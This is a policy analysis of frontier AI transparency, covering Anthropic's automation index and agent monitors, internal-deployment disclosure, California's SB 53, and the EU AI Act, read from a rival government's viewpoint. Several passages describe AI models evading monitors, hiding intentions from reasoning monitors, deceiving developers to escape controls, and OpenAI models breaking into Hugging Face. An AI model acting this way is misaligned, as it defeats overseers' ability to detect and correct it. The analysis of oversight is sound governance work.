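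In the introduction to an earlier risk report, Anthropic said it had redacted passages that would make misuse easier, along with commercially sensitive passages whose publication would not bring enough public benefit. Its own stress-testing team and some outside reviewers could read the full text, and it asked the outside reviewers to comment on the redactions. Redacting commercially sensitive passages probably keeps the most useful technical details from competitors, and it also gives the company a lot of room to decide what counts as a secret.

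A minor update can reveal more than a formal assessment. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed a research project from its published list of safety goals to put the resources into another goal first. It added that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". A foreign intelligence service could infer that Anthropic thinks it may be close to a much stronger kind of AI, and that it will probably develop that AI on networks with some connection to the outside world.

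### How much of the research is AI doing?

On 17 September Anthropic published an estimate that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure bears directly on the fear of a runaway breakthrough.

The estimate comes from a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of Anthropic's AI research was at AL3 or above, but none of the areas it measured had reached AL5.

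Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags around 100,000 records a week, and people see about 50 of them. Anthropic estimated that safety work took up 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during one week in July.

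OpenAI had made a comparable announcement earlier that month, in a post called *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still directed the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that someone had needed to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

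A rival's reaction would depend on whether it looked at the index's current level or its trend. Hendrycks and Khoja's trigger for sabotage is AI research that runs without people, which is close to the definition of AL5. The current level is reassuring because Anthropic reports no such work. The trend is much less reassuring. If the share of research led by Claude kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach about half by February 2027 and nearly all a year later. There's no particular reason to expect such steady growth, since the remaining tasks may be the hardest. But an anxious official is quite likely to assume it, and could also reason that the jump from AL4 to AL5 might be quick.

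The share of work that AI leads is also different from the speed of research. Anthropic's estimates of the speedup get smaller as they measure progress more directly, so a government that read only the figure for lines of code would be far more alarmed than one that read all three. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Technical staff surveyed for the Mythos Preview card put their own gain at about four times. In the August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, which is the point at which it thinks AI improving itself may become a serious problem.

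Of these findings, the one about speed would reassure a rival most, if the rival believed it. But Anthropic said it was less confident than before, because its best tests no longer detect improvements in the models.

### Could a rival check the figures?

Outsiders cannot reproduce the index because Anthropic built it from internal work records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that the industry has no standard way to measure automation and that using AI to assess AI's work carries its own risks. A company that wants to look further ahead than it is might overstate its automation, while one worried about regulators might rate the same work as collaboration.

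An outside review of an earlier claim gives some idea of what closer access would show. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic gave the reviewers a non-public document containing an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of faster research. Even so, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's earlier research had found that people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before fully automating it.

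METR criticised the argument, and the conclusion may still have been right. But if a friendly American reviewer with extra documents wasn't persuaded, a Chinese official with only the public version would have less reason to be. The review helps in one respect, because a third party that publicly disagrees with the company is more believable to a suspicious foreign reader than one that always approves.

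Bloomberg's Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its employees. They could at least look at the records behind the index. A more formal check is already available for Anthropic's risk reports. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of them, but had not done so as of the August report.

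Rivals might eventually learn something from regular publication, even if no one checks the figures. Anthropic plans to keep updating them, so a sudden jump or a decision to stop publishing would be visible. During the Second World War, Soviet physicists drew conclusions from the disappearance of American papers on nuclear fission. Foreign analysts would surely notice if Anthropic stopped publishing the index just as Claude's share approached the top of the scale.

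### What pauses and withheld models give away

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August. As OpenAI said, this was evidence that it was willing to slow down. But a competitor could also work out that OpenAI was training future versions of Astra before the first was on sale, and that the delay had lasted only weeks, which left rivals very little time to catch up.

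Such a pause offers rivals limited reassurance. OpenAI decided when it began and ended, smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, and rivals have only the company's word that the large run stopped.

A pause at one company may also make another look more dangerous. When Anthropic said in August that it was not slowing development broadly, an analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking, because everyone else was slowing down. Governments could reason the same way about countries. If every American laboratory stopped for a month, Beijing might relax, or it might see a chance to close the gap.

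A company's reason for withholding a model can also reveal how capable it is. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking skill, which showed foreign governments that it was unusually strong. Anthropic has described Model 2 as an ordinary by-product of research. Without these explanations, foreign governments could not tell the two cases apart, because neither model is on the public market. Anyone who judges American progress by what is on sale will therefore underestimate it.

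### What companies could say about internal use

Until recently nobody had set out in detail what a company should publish about the models it uses on itself. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to do this. They include any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as writing its training code or generating data for the next model, even if customers can use the same model. Their list of questions covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and they pick out four to answer first:

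- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how will it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ, broadly, from those of the public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Under one proposal, a company would write a new report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changes significantly. It would publish a short version and give the details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators.

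The last question is probably the most valuable to a foreign government. If experts still check most changes, people are directing the research, and a fall in that share would be an early warning of the kind of recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja fear. The answer would also give competitors almost no help. Answering the second question would reveal Model 2 and its successors at every company, and could calm or frighten a rival, depending on the size of the difference.

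Charnock and colleagues address several objections to disclosure. Details of how a company uses its models could expose its methods to competitors, and details of its monitoring could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, evade that monitoring. A company might investigate its own practices less thoroughly if it had to publish what it found, or use a competitor's lower standards to excuse its own. They reply that companies can publish summaries, delay releasing sensitive facts or share them in confidence. They add that companies have already disclosed a good deal without obvious harm, as when OpenAI described how it monitors its coding agents.

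They would like to know what share of a company's everyday computing goes to internal models, because a shift towards internal use suggests that research is becoming more automated. Their most important concession is that competitors who saw such a shift might feel forced to speed up their own automation. Where a summary would not remove this risk, they would send the figures only to third parties or regulators. They think the overall danger of encouraging a race is minimal because openness improves oversight of the companies. That answer works reasonably well for competition between companies under the same regulator, but much less well for competition between states, because a Chinese official gains little reassurance from knowing that Californian regulators have read a confidential report.

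Charnock and colleagues also concede that reports are hard to verify without access to the models. In May 2026 METR published the first assessment of the risks of internal use across several companies, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues see this kind of assessment as a good way to check what companies claim. They also think companies have little incentive to mislead, since regulators can use a published statement against them if it later turns out to be false. A foreign government could not do this, and by the time it discovered that a reassuring report was wrong, the breakthrough it feared might already have happened.

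## What do American state laws add to the public record?

Much of what foreign governments can read about American AI is public because companies chose to publish it, and they could stop. Californian law did not require Anthropic to tell the public about Model 2, for example. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, removed a small part of that choice. It requires the largest developers to publish some facts about their models and send others to a state agency in confidence.

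The law replaced a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training and outside audits, and imposed heavy penalties for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then asked a group of academics for advice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, describes the new bill as a "very light-touch approach". Developers have to explain how they handle catastrophic risks, but the state sets no standard for handling them.

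Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

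### Who has to file, and what filing reveals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any "frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations or has started training one that it intends to take past that threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most of the bill's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

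A large developer that publishes a framework under the law reveals to rivals that it has passed both thresholds. The compute threshold is more than 300 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. But it is only a minimum, so a company that has just passed it publishes the same kind of document as one that has used fifty times as much compute. Foreign governments could already tell without a filing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had passed it.

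The signal would be more informative from a newcomer. Because the duty begins when training does, a company not thought to be near the frontier could reveal a very large training run by publishing a framework and citing SB 53 as the reason. Without that citation, the framework would be weak evidence of such a run, since Cohere and others published frameworks before any American law required one.

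### Published and confidential duties

| Duty | Who has it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | large developers | at all times, with any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days | the public |
| Basic transparency report | all frontier developers | by the time a new or substantially modified model is deployed | the public |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | large developers | in the transparency report | the public |
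| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | large developers | every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | all frontier developers | within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |

The framework must cover the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The basic transparency report contains facts found in any product launch, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only the summaries that large developers add are of much interest abroad. A company can put all of this in a system card, so the law did not create a new kind of document. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, contrasts this public reporting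 with the EU's AI Act, under which similar information goes directly to regulators.

None of these duties covers the amount of training compute, the model's architecture or the training method. The law uses compute to determine which companies it covers but doesn't require them to disclose the amount. A separate California statute, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data since January 2026. Analysts can consult this documentation when a system card gives too little detail about training data.

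SB 53 reveals even less about what the federal government does with AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A military customer might therefore be able to prevent disclosure of some uses of a model by requiring secrecy in its contract.

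### The confidential half

The law counts a model as deployed when a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. The law requires no transparency report for a model that only the developer's staff use. The risks of such a model appear in the summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency.

An earlier version of the bill would have made the internal-use assessments public. Legislators changed this in September 2025, in amendments meant to answer the bill's opponents. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The change to the assessments probably mattered most to foreign readers, who could otherwise have read every large developer's own assessment of the models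 it had not released.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign state could steal a model and use it quietly without the company having to report it. A loss of control also has to cause death or injury. The one category that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

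California's public-records law does not cover the incident reports, the internal-use summaries or whistleblower reports. The Legislature said it exempted them because publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year. So few companies exceed the compute threshold that a well-informed reader might still guess which one an entry was about.

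### California's case for publishing

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by Governor Newsom, argues that general information about a model's risks can be public without harming security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. It says specific vulnerabilities need more care and should be disclosed first to the people who can fix them. It points out that in computer security, secrecy has proved a poor defence and coordinated disclosure of flaws makes users safer.

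They make a similar distinction for trade secrets. Companies can safely publish what their competitors already know, and can give more sensitive material to a government that keeps its files secure. Both points rest on the claim that AI companies do not yet have to give up security or innovation to be more open. The industry is young and its norms are immature, so better practice could still improve transparency with little or no harm to either.

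This seems right about hackers and commercial competitors, and SB 53 divides public from confidential information in much the same way. But a rival government reads general information about risk differently. The statement "Our model can break into well-defended networks on its own" gives a hacker no method, but it would alarm a defence ministry. A ministry is also likely to know already about risks that other models have shown, while the most capable models are often the first to show a new one.

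### How companies have used redaction

SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever is "necessary" from the documents it publishes to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. By including national security, legislators in effect accepted that foreign governments would read what developers publish.

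The clearest examples of redaction from 2026 are in documents that the law does not require. Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes as voluntary and which has a section on redactions. METR saw five passages that Anthropic left out of the public version of a separate report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. The contents page of one of Anthropic's general risk reports, which cover several kinds of catastrophic risk, lists a whole appendix as redacted. A foreign analyst can still see that it comes between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights.

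Anthropic redacted one incident in full in its August report. According to The Next Web, the company had given an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and Slack channels and asked whether the draft misrepresented or over-redacted anything. The model's review rated the redacted incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and suggested publishing a more abstract account. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but left the incident out. The redaction clause in California's law probably doesn't cover a company's voluntary reports, so state regulators would have had little basis to object.

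Outside reviewers provide some check on redactions. In its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) discussed the redactions Anthropic planned for the public version. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic now promises an independent review when a report on a "highly capable" model is "significantly redacted". But the bar for "highly capable" is very high, and Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

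Judging by the documents they have written for SB 53, companies may seldom need its redaction clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has to cover the security of unreleased weights. It lists encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor authentication and approval by more than one person, along with some common security certifications. A bank could list the same measures for its customer records, and a company that can meet its duty in such general terms has nothing to redact.

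### Did the law reveal anything new?

The companies expected little to change. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of CSET says the companies the law covers were "basically already doing these things". All twelve safety frameworks that METR compared were public before the law took effect, and companies had been publishing system cards for years.

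Anthropic voluntarily published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, then published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy SB 53. Anthropic says the new framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and that much of it reflects practices the company had followed for years. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, finds it much thinner than the older policy because it defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards at each one. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on this subject. If Gallagher is right, a foreign reader learns less from the document written to satisfy the law than from the voluntary one.

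OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May, almost five months after the law took effect. It is the company's public framework for both California and the EU, so not everything in it can be attributed to California's law. The highest tiers for cyberattack and biological weapons closely match the Critical definitions OpenAI was already using, but the section on loss of control is more informative. In its second tier, a model can reliably evade many kinds of test and hide its intentions from people who monitor its written reasoning. In the third, it outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and is too stealthy for monitoring to rule out an escape. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, but they show a rival what kind of model the company thinks it could no longer supervise.

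The framework also helps explain a phrase that puzzled readers in August, when OpenAI said it "could not rule out" a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. An analyst who had read the May document would have known that the phrase could describe a precaution.

The law probably improves the reliability of the public record more than it adds to its contents. Stelling and colleagues had found companies weakening their commitments without clearly explaining the changes. A large developer must now publish any material change to its legal framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. These rules give a suspicious government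 slightly more reason to believe what developers publish.

That reason is not very strong, because the penalties are small. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion at the time, so it would have taken in $1 million in less than half an hour.

### Disputes over compliance

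The first public test of California's SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore SB 53. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework required extra safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

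OpenAI denied any violation. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It judged from indirect tests and its own experts' opinions that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The watchdog replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of independent work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

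The argument was more useful to a foreign reader than the framework, because OpenAI disclosed in its defense that it had no definitive way to measure how long a model can work alone. That ability matters a great deal to anyone worried about AI taking over AI research, so a government should be cautious about any reassurance that depends on measuring it.

On 12 February, Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about safety evaluations, Google pointed to its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, then said it had done others but did not publish them. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. SB 53 requires a new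 report for a "substantially modified" model, but lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides when a model qualifies. An outsider who relied only on the reports could have missed a large jump in ability for a week.

Numerical commitments are easier to check. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy any model that scored above 50% for dishonesty on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. SB 53 had not yet taken effect. A similar breach of a framework required by that law would now be a violation that anyone could spot, which gives companies a reason to leave such numbers out.

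A company can drop a safety commitment without breaching the framework it filed under the law if the commitment appears only in its voluntary policy. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it abandoned its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety standards. Two months earlier, it had said SB 53 would ensure that companies could not quietly abandon such commitments. Anthropic announced the change openly. In explaining it, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A foreign analyst may still want to reread the company's older assessments with that pressure in mind.

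### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are part of the same wave of state legislation. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November, according to 2026 reports by WXXI News and Mondaq. Like SB 53, it requires frontier companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher. If New York publishes the list of registered developers, a rival could learn which companies the state thinks the Act covers.

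In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described bills under discussion in New York and Illinois that would have required companies to publish their safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. California dropped its own audit requirement that September. New York's law seems to lack one too, since Gallagher describes it, like California's, as leaving companies to verify their own compliance.

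An Illinois law that kept the audits would add a second confidential channel. An auditor would see test records and internal procedures that the public never sees, and a foreign government would learn at most whether the company had passed. The auditor would resemble the third party that Coe and Vaynman propose. But it would check the company against the company's own framework, so a pass would be only as reassuring as the promises in that framework. Gallagher makes the same objection to auditing Anthropic against its compliance framework, an audit the company would probably pass because it designed the framework to be easy to pass.

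### A disaster agency as an espionage target

The Office of Emergency Services now receives documents that would be valuable to any intelligence service. It holds every large developer's quarterly summaries, which may describe the risks of models the public doesn't know about. Stolen summaries would reveal the most about companies that publish little about internal use. The law requires the agency to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know and to take "all necessary precautions", but doesn't specify the precautions.

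Martinez, in the *American University Business Law Review*, points out that the redaction clause covers only published documents. Companies presumably have to send the state their full text, including any secrets that belong to business partners. This may overstate the danger, because the law requires only a summary written by the company, whose lawyers can leave out most of what a thief would want. The weights and code stay with the company. The most likely loss is a set of short comparative accounts of how risky each American developer thinks its unreleased models are. These would not help anyone build a model, but they would be valuable to a government trying to judge who was ahead.

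The Attorney General or the agency may share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. Each recipient is another place from which the reports could be stolen. The clause that allows this sharing does not mention the internal-use summaries.

A stolen summary might also be more convincing than a published one. Foreign officials may suspect that a company writes its public reports partly to calm them. The company has less reason to understate risks when it reports confidentially to a Californian agency and faces a penalty for misleading statements. If the summaries described modest risks, a foreign government that stole them could even be reassured. No sensible government would rely on that, and alarming summaries would be equally convincing.

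### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override all or part of SB 53. The law also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting system. On 20 March 2026 the White House published legislative recommendations that, according to Gallagher, called for overriding state AI laws and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent checks or minimum standards. Anthropic also wants a national law, but one that keeps the public frameworks, system cards and whistleblower protections.

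The White House recommendations don't have legal force by themselves. Unless Congress acts on them, California's duties remain in place and New York's begin on 1 January 2027.

If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the quarterly summaries would probably stop, though foreign governments were never meant to see those. Companies would probably keep publishing system cards and frameworks as long as it suited them commercially. The bigger loss would be the legal duty to keep publishing and to explain changes. At present, if a large developer released a new frontier model without a report on its risks, a foreign analyst could conclude that it had broken the law. Without SB 53, the analyst would have to guess whether the company was hiding something or had just stopped bothering to publish.

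## What does the EU require, and who sees it?

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. American developers that do so would have to comply even if Congress overrode every state law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act through its AI Office. A foreign regulator can therefore demand information about American models that their developers don't publish at home, including figures that California's law doesn't require.

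### The duties in the Act

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The developer must keep the technical documentation listed in Annex XI and give it to the AI Office on request. Companies that build products on the model receive a different set of information, listed in Annex XII. Developers must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training content.

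Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced ones. Their developers must test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines that hold them. As Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, the Act relieves some open-source developers of documentation duties, but not if their model has systemic risk. A company such as DeepSeek would still have to follow the rules for such a model even if it let everyone download it.

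The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets this test or will meet it, so the AI Office may learn of a large training run before it ends. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A foreign government would learn very little from an entry for OpenAI or Google, but it would learn something important if the list included a company that few people thought capable of building such a model.

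These duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on sale. The Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act describes most of these duties in general terms. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, sets out specific steps for meeting them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

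Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. In the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No Chinese developer was among the original signatories. The AI Office can therefore expect regular reports on the best American models, but it has to ask Chinese companies for comparable information.

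### The documentation form, item by item

Signatories can meet their basic documentation duty by filling in the *Model Documentation Form*, which shows whether each item is meant for the AI Office, member states' national authorities, or companies that build on the model.

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's name, release dates and any earlier model it modifies | yes | yes | yes |
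| Evidence that a copy is authentic | yes | yes | no |
| Architecture, in about 20 words | yes | yes | yes |
| Main design choices in the model | yes | yes | no |
| Number of parameters | two significant figures | one of eight ranges | one of eight ranges |
| Intended or banned uses, and suitable products | yes | yes | yes |
| Hardware, software and technical means for using it in a product | no | no | yes |
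| Training process and the reasons for key choices, in about 600 words | yes | yes | no |
| Types of data, broad sources and cleaning methods | yes | yes | yes |
| How the company obtained the data and screened it for illegal content and bias | yes | yes | no |
| Amount of data | two significant figures | one significant figure | no |
| Training time | days, and days of chip use | one of four ranges | no |
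| Training compute | two significant figures | order of magnitude | no |
| Energy for training, and compute for running the model | yes | yes | no |

The EU's form covers model size and training compute, data and method. The leading 2026 system cards disclose almost nothing about these. Only the AI Office can get the precise numbers, while national authorities receive less precise ones.

Some of these numbers reveal more when combined. Companies must report training time both in calendar days and in "hardware days", the days worked by each chip, added together. The form's examples are 90 calendar days, 400,000 days on Nvidia's A100 chips and 200,000 on its newer H100s. Dividing the chip figures by 90 gives an average of about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s in use. A foreign ministry with a company's real figures could estimate the size of the company's training cluster in the same way, then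 compare it with known datacentres.

The AI Office doesn't automatically hold any of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces the Code's introductory note, says the office must give a legal basis and a purpose for each request and can ask only for items strictly necessary for its work at the time. Until the office makes a request, the completed form stays with the company, which must keep old versions until ten years after the model's release.

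Under the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), developers give companies that build on their models the part of the form meant for them, without waiting for a formal request. Developers also normally answer these companies' further necessary questions within 14 days. These companies are the largest group of readers, and a foreign intelligence service could probably join them through an ordinary software firm, but it would gain little. For instance, the top range for parameters is "more than one trillion", so a frontier developer that ticks it reveals almost nothing about its model's size.

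### The Model Report

The Model Report reveals much more than the form, and signatories must provide it without being asked. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) requires a report for each model with systemic risk by the time the model goes on the market. The report sets out the company's case that the risks are acceptable, along with its safeguards and any available reports by outside evaluators. For its most capable models on the market, the company must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due out in less than a month, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

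A rival laboratory would probably turn first to the part of a company's report that answers Measure 7.5, which requires companies to tell the AI Office about anything in a new model that materially changes the wider risk landscape. One of the Code's examples is a scaling law that suggests a new way to improve models. A scaling law is a regular relationship between a model's performance and something like its size or training compute. The other examples are a new architecture that materially improves on the state of the art, a training method that makes it easier to spread one training run over many machines or sites, and signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder to follow.

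Three of these four come close to the recipes that system cards leave out. If the discovery that Anthropic would not describe in the Mythos Preview card was a new architecture or scaling law, Measure 7.5 would probably require the company to tell the AI Office something about it if it sold the resulting model in Europe. The Code calls for descriptions and summaries, so the company could withhold the working details. Even so, a laboratory a few months behind could save a lot of time by learning which idea had worked.

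The distributed training example matters to governments as well as competitors. If a company could train a leading model across many ordinary sites, governments could learn less about its progress from satellite photographs and power lines. That would weaken Hendrycks and Khoja's expectation that states could find and disable a rival's project.

A signatory's Model Report must also describe in general terms how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ from the current ones. In its safety framework, which the AI Office receives in full, the company must estimate when it will exceed the highest level of risk that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Together these passages would give a foreign reader something close to each company's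 private forecast of its own progress.

Reports to the AI Office may also reveal models that aren't for sale. Anthropic probably doesn't owe the office a separate report on the unreleased Model 2, but its report on the next model it sells might have to mention Model 2 among the means of further development.

### Redaction and the public version

Under Measure 7.7 of the Code, companies must give the AI Office the Model Report without redactions, "unless they are required by national security laws to which ...". SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, but the Code doesn't let them withhold trade secrets from the regulator. The national security exception covers American laws, so the US government could require redactions that the EU couldn't reverse.

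A company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith. It must still immediately send an interim version that includes the information under Measure 7.5, so it can't withhold the most sensitive technical material until the full report is ready.

The public receives much less. Measure 10.2 commits companies to publish a summary of the Model Report only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. The summary must include a high-level description of the risk assessment and the safeguards, which a typical system card already contains.

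The Act requires a separate public summary of training content for every general-purpose model. The AI Office's template divides the data into categories such as web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data and synthetic data. Writers and publishers can use the summary to find out whether a company may have used their work. A foreign laboratory might learn from it how much a competitor relies on synthetic data, although some details, including the number of data points, remain confidential.

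### What the Commission has asked for

The Commission began using its new powers on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after receiving them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

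Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. The first covered how companies protect their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, whether outside experts test the models, and how companies monitor models already on sale. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Arab 48 reports that they included Chinese companies, which means Brussels can question both sides of the rivalry even though only one side signed the Code.

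A developer that gives a false answer, or none, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's sale in the EU.

Under the Code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. The report would cover how the breach happened and which safeguards failed. California defines incidents more narrowly, so the EU could learn of a theft by a foreign state that is never reported to California.

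Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that companies had reported incidents as required, but that she had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her explaining that companies don't always know what their own agents are doing. The AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions the previous Friday, 6 November.

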